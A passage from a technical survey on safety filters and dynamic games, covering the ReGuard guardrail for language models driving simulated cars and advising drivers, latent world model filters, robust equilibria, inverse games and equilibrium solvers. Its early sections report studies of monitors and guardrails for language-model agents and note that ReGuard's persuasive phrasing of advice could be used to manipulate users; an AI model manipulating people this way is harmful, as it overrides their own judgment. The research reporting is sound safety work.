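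The researchers next used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove simulated cars, and compared it with a refusal-based guardrail modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier. ReGuard gave the highest success rate for all three. The refusal-based guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, and it did not help the cars reach their goal. The test put refusal at a disadvantage because the simulated car could not brake, whereas a chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions can usually refuse safely.

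Giving the refusal-based guardrail a good fallback barely helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away. A monitor has to intervene early enough for its fallback to work, so ReGuard learns the monitor and the fallback together.

The shopping test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard kept seven within the $50 budget, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The small model that ReGuard is based on kept five within it.

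The advice task comes closest to the human–AI game, but another language model played the driver. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it classified as dangerous, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering action and, for the second driver, said that only urgent advice would work, so the test measures whether ReGuard can phrase advice persuasively but not whether it can work out what a person needs to hear. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could use the same methods to manipulate users.

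### An adversary inside a learned model

ReGuard learned in simulators that supplied the true consequences of each action. Robots that handle soft or slippery objects often have no such simulator, so researchers train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change. They can then solve the safety problem using the network's predictions.

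It is hard to decide what the adversary may do there. An engineer can limit a gust of wind in metres per second, but a change to one of a thousand latent numbers has no obvious physical meaning. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, let the adversary alter the network's prediction as long as the result stays close to the original, by a measure calibrated on recorded runs, and does not lead to states unlike any in the training data.

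They tested the method, LUCID, on a simulated robot arm that tilts one block to slide another onto a third. The robot doesn't know the sliding block's mass or friction. With one of the task controllers, the results were:

| Filter | Tasks completed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Based on average predictions | 45% | 54% |
| Worst case, without the second limit | 0% | 43% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |

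Without the second limit, the adversary could make the network predict physically impossible falls, and the filter intervened so much that the robot never finished its task. LUCID cut failures from 44% to 13% on a real robot that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate.

A latent state can also leave out facts that matter for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes networks that predict images accurately but cannot determine whether the current situation is safe, or can detect a failure but not predict it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calculate how many safe actions a filter must reject as a result. They sort recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. If a filter makes one decision per cell, rejecting an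 unsafe action means rejecting every action in its cell. So if 30% of the safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that accepts no recorded unsafe action must reject at least 30% of the safe ones.

In the navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels separated safe from unsafe actions best, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions. Likewise, in the example of the child in the kitchen, a chatbot that can't tell a metal bowl from a china one has to treat every bowl as metal or ask which it is.

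### Where would the dynamics come from?

Nobody has equations for how a conversation will develop. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that safety analysis can instead use generative models, which already learn to predict people and the world, and that the analysis will improve as the models do. They accept that this will probably give only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators don't yet exist for many of the tasks that AI agents perform.

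Recent tests of language models as predictors have had mixed results. *SafePred* (2026) reports that a guardrail based on predicted consequences made computer-using agents safer, though its reasoning and safety policy limited the gains. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with a guardrail that could block actions based on such predictions. In office-style digital tasks, compliance with safety rules rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for all four models. In simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. Token use with the guardrail was about six times as high as without it in the digital tasks and three times as high in the household ones.

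Zhao and colleagues also found that predictions got worse further into the future, where they matter most in a safety game. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider. These guardrails rely on a language model's forecasts and do not solve a game, so the results are evidence against the forecasts but not against worst-case reasoning itself.

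A safety filter can be more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, uses the errors to set a range of possible states, and acts as if the least safe state in that range were the true one.

### Can harm have a margin?

A safety game also needs a number for how close the person is to harm, which is obvious for a car or a shopping budget but not for distress or humiliation. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources: rules set by society, common sense extracted from language models, direct feedback from users, and needs that the AI infers from a person's behaviour. As anecdotal evidence for the second, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helped a child make popcorn, and GPT-4 identified the risk that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. *Preemptive Detection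 and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) instead trains a classifier on examples of harmful text and uses its score as the number. This score is easier to obtain, but it measures the model's text rather than the effect on the reader.

The objection is weaker in an exact worst-case game, because the safe set depends only on the margin's sign. Designers need to agree on what counts as harm, but not on whether a burn is twice as bad as a lost deposit. The margin's size matters again when the equation contains an average. In the earlier example with values of 3 and −1, changing the −1 to −100 lowers the average from 2.6 to −7.3, so the filter blocks a reply it previously allowed.

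People also differ in what harms them, but ReGuard has to be trained for one fixed definition of harm. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a partial remedy for robots, a filter that lets users specify at run time what to avoid by supplying an image of it.

### What might a person do?

The assumed limits on human behaviour are the hardest part to justify. Bajcsy and Fisac would let designers set these limits anywhere from allowing every possible action to allowing only reasonable ones, and use language models to generate examples of what people might say. They add that the filter needs only a set of plausible actions, not the probability of each, and that a broad set protects people who behave unusually.

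But if H(z) contains every possible action, no state is safe, because a child may microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot says. If it contains only reasonable actions, the guarantee fails for a child who ignores the chatbot's warning. The designers of the following car in the previous section faced the same choice when deciding how hard to assume the leader could brake, but they could measure how well brakes work.

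Calibration on recorded behaviour can replace some of this guesswork. However, the usual statistical guarantee depends on new cases resembling the recorded ones, and a filter changes the conversations people have. A user who learns that a chatbot becomes cautious at the word "microwave" may stop using the word.

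## What if the other agents do not play the equilibrium?

A list of plausible actions leaves open which ones the other agents will probably take, while a Nash equilibrium predicts exactly how each agent will act. Several assumptions lie between these two extremes, and each requires different knowledge and fails in a different way.

| What agent 1 assumes about agent 2 | What agent 1 must know | How the assumption can fail |
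|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | The joint plan, and that agent 2 accepts it | Agent 2 does less than its share |
| It plays the Nash equilibrium | Agent 2's cost, and which equilibrium it has in mind | Agent 2 makes mistakes or wants something else |
| It responds with errors | Agent 2's cost and the typical size of its errors | The errors lean one way, or a rare one is disastrous |
| It reasons only a few steps ahead | How many steps, and where its reasoning starts | A prediction that is one step off can be far out |
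| It does its worst | The limits on agent 2's actions | The limits are wrong, or the caution costs too much |

The table below quantifies these failures by listing agent 1's cost in the one-step hazard game. The rows are the actions agent 1 might choose, and the columns are what agent 2 might actually do.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 adds 1/4 | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 removes 1/3 | Agent 2 removes 2/5 |
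|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 (Nash) | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| −2/5 (its share of the joint plan) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| −1/2 (expects no help) | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| −5/8 (expects agent 2 to add 1/4) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A cautious agent, which expects no help, does better than a Nash agent if agent 2 does nothing. If agent 2 plays its Nash action, the cautious agent has a cost of about 0.28 instead of 0.22, but only 1/6 of the hazard remains instead of 1/3. Whether its caution was a mistake depends on whether the cost function includes everything the designer cares about.

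### Errors and short-sightedness

In a common model of imperfect agents, costlier actions are less likely but still possible. Agent 2 chooses u₂ with probability density proportional to exp(−J₂/τ), where a larger τ means more noise. In the hazard game, this gives a normal distribution around agent 2's best response, with variance τ/4. Agent 2 still removes 1/3 on average, so agent 1's best action is unchanged, but the noise raises agent 1's expected cost by τ/4.

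This reassuring result depends on the quadratic cost. Suppose a final hazard above 1/2 would be fatal. With τ = 0.04, agent 2's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and two agents aiming for a final hazard of 1/3 would exceed the limit about 5% of the time even if agent 1 made no errors.

*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses noisy strategies of this kind as a reference for how agents normally behave. Each agent's cost includes a penalty for departing from the reference, and the penalty's weight rises in risky situations. In the model, agents therefore optimise less and follow the reference more when they are close to danger. That is plausible for a startled driver, but it makes the prediction rely most on the reference in situations where a wrong prediction does the most harm.

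Agents may also stop reasoning early. Suppose that a level-0 agent does nothing, a level-1 agent plays its best response to level 0, a level-2 agent plays its best response to level 1, and so on. From level 1 onwards, the actions are −1/2, −1/4, −3/8 and so on, which are the repeated best responses we saw earlier. If agent 1 believes that agent 2 is at level 1, agent 1 should remove only 1/4 of the hazard. But if agent 2 is actually at level 2, it also removes 1/4, so half of the hazard remains and agent 1's cost is 0.31.

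*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) cites Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments with guessing games, in which the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction, such as two-thirds, of the group's average guess. In equilibrium, everybody guesses zero, but somebody who guesses zero usually loses because most people don't follow the reasoning all the way to zero.

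Short-sightedness about time has a different effect. Suppose agent 2 in the two-step hazard game treats the first step as if it were the last. It then removes 1/3 at that step, instead of the 2/13 it removes in the feedback equilibrium. If agent 1 knows this, it removes only 4/33 at the first step. Agent 1's cost over both steps falls from 0.130 to 0.081, while agent 2's rises to 0.177. Agent 2 removes more of the hazard because it does not see that agent 1 could remove some of it later.

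### A price on deviating from the equilibrium

A second paper by Velasevic and colleagues sets out a way to choose any degree of trust between full reliance on the equilibrium and none. In the strategically robust equilibrium of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026), each agent imagines an adversary that controls all the others and pays a penalty for departing from their expected actions. Agent i chooses its action to minimise

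max over d of [Jᵢ(uᵢ, d) − m|d − u₋ᵢ|²],

where u₋ᵢ is what the others are expected to do and d is what the adversary makes them do instead. In a game with several steps, the adversary pays the penalty at each one. The strategies are in equilibrium if no agent can lower this worst-case cost by changing only its own strategy. When m is very large, deviations are too expensive for the adversary and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Reducing m makes the agents more cautious.

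In the one-step hazard game, m has to be greater than 1, or the adversary could make agent 1's cost infinite. If both agents use the same m, each chooses −m/(3m − 1).

| m | Each agent removes | Hazard left | Cost to each | Cost to an agent if the other does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.520 |
| 1.2 | 0.462 | 0.077 | 0.219 | 0.503 |
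| Just above 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

At m = 2, the agents reach the joint optimum without any agreement. Each does more in case the other does less than expected, and this corrects the Nash equilibrium, where both do too little. Agent 1 is also guaranteed a cost of at most 0.24 plus twice the square of agent 2's deviation from −2/5.

A lone cautious agent does worse. If only agent 1 uses m = 2 and agent 2 knows it, agent 1 removes 1/2 and agent 2 cuts its effort to 1/4. Agent 1's cost rises to 0.31 and agent 2's falls to 0.125.

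To connect the idea with robust control, Velasevic and colleagues add a second penalty, s|d|², on the size of the adversary's actions. Together, the two penalties act like a single penalty with weight s + m, centred on a fraction m/(s + m) of the expected action. As m shrinks to zero, so does that fraction, so the expected action no longer matters and the agent faces an H-infinity problem. In the hazard game with s = 4, for example, agent 1 removes 4/7, as the defender did at its last step against an adversary with the same penalty.

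### When the robust equilibrium exists

Velasevic and colleagues prove that a linear-quadratic game with feedback and a fixed number of steps has exactly one subgame-perfect robust equilibrium if three conditions hold at every step. Each agent's cost must curve upwards in its own action and downwards in its adversary's, which prevents infinite costs, and the linear equations for all the gains must have a unique solution, as in an ordinary linear-quadratic game. A coupled Riccati recursion then gives the strategies, with an extra set of gains for the adversaries.

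For open-loop games with convex costs and constraints, there is a test that guarantees a unique equilibrium when the game passes it. If the agents' actions are also bounded, a simple gradient method is certain to find that equilibrium. In the one-step hazard game, the test becomes m² < 8(m − 1), which holds for m between about 1.17 and 6.83. The game has a unique equilibrium for every m above 1, so failing the test does not rule one out.

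A game that never ends can have many ordinary Nash equilibria or none. But if s is large enough for each agent's H-infinity problem to have a solution, and m is small enough, there is exactly one robust equilibrium within a chosen range of gains, and agents who repeatedly play their best responses converge to it. We can make this range as wide as we like by making m small enough, but doing so almost removes the link between the agents, leaving each to solve its own robust control problem.

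### What the tests found

The first test is the three-step shared-hazard game. In the version in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, agent 2 follows its Nash strategy plus a constant random error with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the initial hazard. When agent 1 switched from its Nash strategy to the robust one with m = 1.2, its median cost fell from 1.35 to 1.26 and its 95th percentile fell from 10.80 to 8.12. Its 5th percentile rose from 0.04 to 0.32, so the robust strategy did worse when agent 2's error happened to favour agent 1.

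Another test used five controllers connected in a star, with the central one trying to reach a target. Making the central controller robust raised its cost from 2.45 to 4.51 when the others behaved as expected, but lowered it from 19.70 to 9.18 when two of the outer four were hostile. The hostile controllers used the exact strategy that the robust controller was designed to withstand, so this test shows the most favourable case for robustness.

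Velasevic and colleagues also simulated four vehicles driving in a line, each meant to keep a gap of 20 to the one in front. When the gaps started at 5, followers with a low m settled above 20, while those with a high m approached 20 from below. When the gaps started at 20, the level of caution, set by m, made no difference.

In several tests, robustness lowered the agents' total cost even when nobody deviated, as in the hazard game at m = 2. The researchers call this a "free lunch", but it may harm people outside the game. In a model of four competing firms, profits rose from 46.3 at m = 5 to 53.0 at m = 2, then fell to 48.5 at m = 1. The firms gained because caution led them to produce less, which would raise prices for their customers.

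The protection can also greatly increase an agent's total cost. In the example that opens both papers, a hazard grows by 5% per step if nobody acts. Under the Nash strategies, it shrinks by about 2% per step, but it would grow again if agent 2 stopped helping. If agent 1 uses m = 1.2, the hazard falls by more than half at each step, but solving the equations for a long game shows that agent 2 then does almost nothing. If nobody deviates, agent 1's total cost with m = 1.2 is about 0.44 times the square of the initial hazard, compared with 0.03 times in the Nash equilibrium.

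### Hostile for a few seconds

An agent can also vary its trust over time. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, start from the way careful drivers allow for others being briefly distracted. Their car plans as if every other agent i had the cost

Jᵢ = ∫ g_adv,i dt from 0 to T_adv + ∫ g_coop,i dt from T_adv to T.

During the first period, the other cars' cost includes their squared distance to the planning car, so they try to get close to it. Afterwards, they try to keep their distance again. Only the planning car has to satisfy the collision-avoidance constraint. It solves the whole game for a local feedback equilibrium, carries out the start of its plan, then solves the game again.

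The same idea gives an intermediate level of caution in the two-step hazard game. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to add 1/4 at the first step and then play the equilibrium, agent 1 removes 0.23 at the first step. It removes 0.15 if it expects equilibrium play throughout, and 0.50 if it expects agent 2 to add 1/4 at both steps.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated traffic scenes, each lasting 15 seconds. In the first, a car approaches from the opposite direction. With no hostile period (T_adv = 0), the planning car stays close to the middle of its lane, and its plan assumes the other car will avoid it. With a hostile period of 5 seconds, it swerves outwards early. Even a small swerve is enough to ensure that a collision could happen only after the hostile period had ended. In the second scene, a car turns left at an intersection where there is also a pedestrian, and a hostile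 period of just one second makes the planning car speed up and swerve to the right. The planner solved each problem in less than a second.

These are plans, however, and no independent driver took part, so the simulations don't show how many collisions the method prevents. The other agents are also less dangerous than in the worst case, because they still care about their lanes, speeds and effort while they are hostile. Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the longest T_adv that does not change the normal plan too much. That limits the inconvenience of driving defensively, but it isn't based on how long drivers actually stay distracted.

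### Inferring costs from behaviour

An agent can try to work out what the others want instead of guarding against every possible goal. The problem of inferring costs from observed behaviour is called an inverse game. Suppose that agent 2's cost in the one-step hazard game is x² + r·u₂², with r unknown. At a Nash equilibrium, agent 2's slope condition gives r = −x/u₂. If agent 1 sees agent 2 remove 1/5 (u₂ = −1/5) and a hazard of 2/5 remain (x = 2/5), it can conclude that r = 2.

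With several steps and noisy sensors, the path itself is uncertain. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, describes a method that estimates the path and the costs together. Let y be the measurements and θ the unknown weights in the agents' costs. The problem is to

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0.

Here p is the probability of the measurements given the states and actions. The constraint G = 0 collects the dynamics, costate equations and slope conditions of an open-loop Nash equilibrium. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, independent and equally large, this means minimising

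Σₜ |y(t) − h(x(t))|²,

where h(x) is what the sensors would read without noise. In other words, the method looks for the costs whose equilibrium path lies closest to the data. Earlier methods instead estimated the path first and then chose the costs that came closest to satisfying the equilibrium conditions on it, so an error in the first stage carried over into the second.

Peters compared the two approaches in simulations of two cars avoiding each other. Each car's cost had five unknown weights, for reaching its goal, keeping its distance, speed, turning and acceleration. The comparison used 880 sets of measurements at 22 noise levels, and each method had to learn from a single encounter. Both recovered the weights when there was no noise, but the older method got worse much faster as noise increased. In 104 of the 880 cases, it inferred costs for which the program could not find an equilibrium.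 When the sensors measured position and direction but not speed, this number rose to 218. The joint method had no such failures.

It was also better at predicting an encounter still in progress. From the first 5 of 25 time steps, it predicted the next 10 more accurately than the older method did from the first 15. The future steps help because the whole path, including the unobserved part, has to satisfy the equilibrium conditions.

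The simulated cars were playing an open-loop Nash equilibrium with costs of the assumed form, so the tests provide little evidence about drivers who do not. In the hazard game, suppose that both agents cooperate and remove 2/5 each. An observer who assumes Nash play would calculate r = (1/5)/(2/5) = 1/2 and conclude that effort adds little to agent 2's cost. The observer would then expect agent 2 to do most of the work even if agent 1 stopped cooperating. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives separate methods for agents that cooperate efficiently, play an open-loop equilibrium or play a feedback equilibrium, but the observer still has to decide which applies.

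### Different costs, same behaviour

Even if the behavioural assumption is right, many cost functions may fit the data. Multiplying an agent's cost by ten does not change its behaviour, and if all the weights are zero, every path is an equilibrium. Peters excludes these cases by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1.

Other ambiguities are harder to resolve. In the hazard game, an agent with cost x² + 2u₂² removes 0.20. An agent with cost (x − 0.2)² + u₂² removes the same amount, although it puts half the weight on effort and aims for a hazard of 0.2 instead of zero. The two are indistinguishable until the initial hazard changes. If it doubles, the first agent removes 0.40 and the second removes 0.53.

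Two cost functions that fit the observed data equally well may give different predictions for a system with slightly different dynamics. This matters because, as *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) points out, the next step after inferring costs is to predict or control such systems.

Recent work on linear-quadratic games therefore looks for every cost that fits. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) shows that, for its class of games, each agent's set of possible costs can be found separately. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) shows that a game whose costs fit the observed equilibrium may have other equilibria, so even the right costs may not predict what the agents will do next. With limited data, the agents' strategies can only be estimated,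 and *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) bounds the resulting error in the costs.

An agent can also plan for several goals that the other agents might have. In what Peters calls a contingency game, a robot makes one plan for the near future and a separate continuation for each possible goal. It estimates when the others' behaviour will reveal which goal they actually have. In simulated driving, this planner was as safe as a more conservative one that assumed the uncertainty would never end, and more efficient.

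### Agents that do not know about each other

All these methods assume that an agent knows there is somebody to model. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, ask what happens if it doesn't, or ignores the others to keep its software simple. Each agent sees only the state and its own actions. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a one-agent model of how the state changes to the latest data.
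2. Calculate the best rule for that model.
3. Follow the rule for a longer period than before, with small random variations that provide new data.

The model is wrong, but the error is harmless. Suppose that x(t+1) = x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t) and that agent 2 follows the rule u₂ = −Kx. Agent 1's data then fit x(t+1) = (1 − K)x(t) + u₁(t). Agent 1 mistakes agent 2's behaviour for a natural tendency of the hazard to shrink, but the best rule for this model is still agent 1's best response to agent 2. When all the agents do this, they exchange approximate best responses without knowing it.

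Chu and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies converge, with probability 1, to the feedback Nash equilibrium they would play if they knew everything. The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each agent must always have a unique best response that changes smoothly with its estimates. The state must remain stable under every combination of allowed strategies. Each round of exact best responses must also shrink the agents' distance from the equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion.

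Even then, convergence is slow. With the standard amount of random variation and a sufficiently stable equilibrium, the error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as long. Simulations of two firms whose output gradually changes the market price matched this rate over about 720 million time steps. The firms earned less than their equilibrium profits while learning. In a market where prices adjusted slowly, publishing the firms' total output made learning about six times faster.

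Learning failed in many runs when the conditions did not hold. In one set of 200 simulations, some of the permitted strategies could destabilise the price, and the price grew without limit in 52% of the runs. In another set, four firms had a single equilibrium, but best responses led away from it. All 200 runs ended up cycling between two sets of strategies, neither of which was an equilibrium.

The one-step hazard game shows how adding agents can cause such a cycle. Two agents that repeatedly respond to each other's last action converge, as we saw earlier. With three agents, the equilibrium is for each to remove 1/4. But if all three start by doing nothing, each responds by removing 1/2. Each agent then responds to the other two's total of 1 by doing nothing, and the cycle repeats forever.

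## Can equilibria be computed for realistic systems and many agents?

The three agents in the last example cycle because they all jump fully to their best responses simultaneously. If each moved only halfway, all three would go from 0 straight to the equilibrium, where each removes 1/4. Smaller steps are a standard remedy in optimisation, because a small enough step down the slope of a cost always lowers it. In a game, smaller steps may not help, because each agent's step also changes the others' costs.

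Suppose two agents each choose a number and want it to be twice the other's, so their costs are (u₁ − 2u₂)² and (u₂ − 2u₁)². The only equilibrium is for both to choose zero. If both start at 0.01 and each uses gradient descent on its own cost, both numbers grow. Either agent would cut its cost by 19% by raising its number by 10% while the other's stayed fixed, but when both raise their numbers by 10%, each agent's cost rises by 21%. However small their steps, the agents converge to zero only if they start with exactly opposite numbers, such as 0.01 and −0.01.

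### When learning misses the equilibrium

The same thing can happen with policy gradient methods, which are widely used in machine learning ("policy" means a strategy). In a linear-quadratic problem, an agent starts with some rule u = −Kx and repeatedly adjusts K slightly in the direction that lowers its cost. With one agent, this converges to the optimal rule. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) showed that several agents using this method may not converge to an equilibrium, even if they start very close to one.

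They first proved that the method can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. But some equilibria repel the agents from almost every nearby starting point, as zero does in the example above. To see how common this is, they drew 1,000 random sets of dynamics for each setting of the other parameters, in games with two agents and two state variables. Depending on the setting, 0% to 25% of the games had such an equilibrium. In two of these games, the agents started near the equilibrium and ended up repeating a cycle of strategies. Averaging the strategies over the cycle did not give the equilibrium either.

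Zero-sum games do not have this problem. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proved convergence for methods in which one agent finds its best response before each step the other takes.

Later work has found general-sum games in which learning succeeds. In *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium*, Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) proved that a variant called natural policy gradient converges from any starting point if the game has a fixed number of steps and enough random noise. This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerns games that never end and have no noise after the start. In *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024) found that policy iteration converged much faster than policy gradients in experiments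 and depended less on the starting strategies.

### Hard games

Complexity theorists ask whether any algorithm could find an equilibrium quickly in every game. They usually study this question for stochastic games, in which the state takes finitely many values and changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the agents' actions.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with a single state and two agents. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. An alternative is to accept a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent can lower its expected cost by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. In a one-step game, linear programming finds such an equilibrium efficiently.

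In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard with two agents who take turns, if the recommendations to the agents may depend only on the current state. With one agent, a near-optimal rule that depends only on the current state is easy to learn.

Their proof relied on turn-taking. If only one agent acts in each state, there is nothing to coordinate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. This left open whether games without turns might be easier. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete when both agents act in every state and only one influences how the state changes.

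The difficulty comes partly from requiring the same recommendations whenever a state recurs. If the recommendations can also depend on the time step, we can work backwards from the last step and solve a linear program for each state. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an efficient way for agents to learn such an equilibrium without knowing the game. But the agents need a common random signal while they play, which two cars from different manufacturers are unlikely to have.

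The number of agents causes a separate problem. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), each agent has five actions. Two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have 9,765,625, so even writing down the costs for ten agents becomes impractical.

The hardness results concern the worst games in a class, so a particular traffic encounter need not be hard to solve. Each stage of a linear-quadratic game, for example, requires solving only a set of linear equations. But the hardness results do explain why solvers for general nonlinear games do not guarantee a global equilibrium.

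### Approximating the game around a path

The racing planner described earlier used iLQGames, a method that Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*. It starts with a guess of every agent's strategy and repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the real, nonlinear system to get everyone's path.
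2. Approximate the dynamics near this path by linear equations and the costs by quadratic ones.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game for its feedback equilibrium, using the coupled Riccati recursion.
4. Move the strategies part of the way towards this solution.

The last step has to be small because the approximation holds only near the current path. With one agent, the software can try several step sizes and keep one that lowers the cost. In a game, a step may lower one agent's cost and raise another's, so there is no such test. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues typically used a small fixed step, such as 1% of the way. They found that it usually converged, but they have no proof that it will.

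For two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, with 14 state variables, the method found a solution in less than a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. In a hardware test of collision avoidance, replanning took less than 50 milliseconds. The work per iteration grows with the cube of the number of agents and the cube of the number of state variables. Each car adds state variables for its own position and speed, so doubling the number of cars doubles both the agents and the state variables, and multiplies the work by about 64. The work grows only linearly with the length of the plan, as *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) notes.

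When the method stops, it has found an exact equilibrium of the approximate game. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that this may not be even a local equilibrium of the real game, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one agent's actions affect another's costs. The solution can also depend on the initial strategies, as it did in a simulated hallway where three people had to swap places.

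*Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games* adapts the method to costs that depend only on the worst moment, such as the smallest distance between two cars. At each iteration, the approximation includes only the moment when an agent's cost is currently highest, plus a small penalty on its actions. With three vehicles and 15 state variables, the method found a plan in less than a second. In a separate simulation with two cars and a pedestrian, replanning typically took about a tenth of a second or less.

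### Solving for everyone's plan at once

iLQGames treats a collision as a large cost, so it can accept a slightly smaller gap in exchange for a faster journey. ALGAMES, by Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), instead treats the minimum gap as a constraint. It looks for an open-loop equilibrium.

At such an equilibrium, the slope of every agent's cost is zero once we include multipliers for the dynamics and constraints. ALGAMES solves these conditions and the dynamics as one system of equations. It uses Newton's method, which replaces the equations with linear approximations near the current guess, solves those and repeats. The agents have no common cost to minimise, but the software can still measure how far the equations are from being satisfied.

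The method handles constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a penalty. Take the two cars that must open a gap of at least 1 and pay u² and v² for giving way. While the gap is too small, car 1 minimises

u² + λ(1 − u − v) + (ρ/2)(1 − u − v)²,

and car 2 minimises the same expression with v² in place of u². With λ = 0 and ρ = 2, each gives way by 1/3, so the gap is short by 1/3. The software then adds ρ times the shortfall to λ and solves again. The shortfall falls to 1/9, then 1/27, and so on. A penalty alone would need an ever larger weight to do this, which makes the equations hard to solve accurately.

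This calculation also determines how much each car gives way. Every split of the gap is an equilibrium, but ALGAMES uses the same λ for both cars, so only an equal split satisfies both slope conditions. An equal split is a reasonable choice, but it gives a gap of 1 only if the other car chooses it too.

ALGAMES solved a motorway merge with three cars in 90 milliseconds, and was about three times as fast as iLQGames when both met the constraints to the same accuracy. It replanned more than 60 times a second. Le Cleac'h and colleagues developed it partly to prevent the "frozen robot" problem, where a planner treats the other cars' predicted paths as fixed, finds no free space and stops. In their example, the car using ALGAMES merges between two others, while one using fixed predictions waits for three cars to pass. But the ALGAMES plan relies on the other cars making room, so the merge is unsafe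 if they don't.

A set of plans where each agent's cost has zero slope is not necessarily an equilibrium, since a cost also has zero slope at a maximum. Di and Lamperski (2020), in *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, therefore add a final check that each agent's plan is a local minimum of its own cost. Their methods use only slopes, so each iteration is simpler than a Newton step, but they need more iterations to converge.

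They also give a condition under which small steps are certain to work. Let G(u) be the list of slopes of each agent's cost with respect to its own actions. For some μ > 0 and any two sets of actions u and v, we need

(G(u) − G(v)) · (u − v) ≥ μ|u − v|².

The one-step hazard game meets this condition with μ = 2, but the game in which each agent wants twice the other's number fails it, because the left-hand side is −4 for u = (1, 1) and v = (0, 0). In most nonlinear games the condition can hold only near the solution, so the guarantee is local.

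### Replanning at every step

Robots usually carry out only the start of a plan and then solve the game again from the new state. Repeating an open-loop calculation produces a feedback rule, but generally not a feedback equilibrium. In the two-step hazard game, two agents that replan would each remove 1/5 at the first step and, after seeing the new hazard, 1/5 at the second. But as we saw when comparing the two information patterns, an agent that knows the other will replan does better by removing only 0.145 at first.

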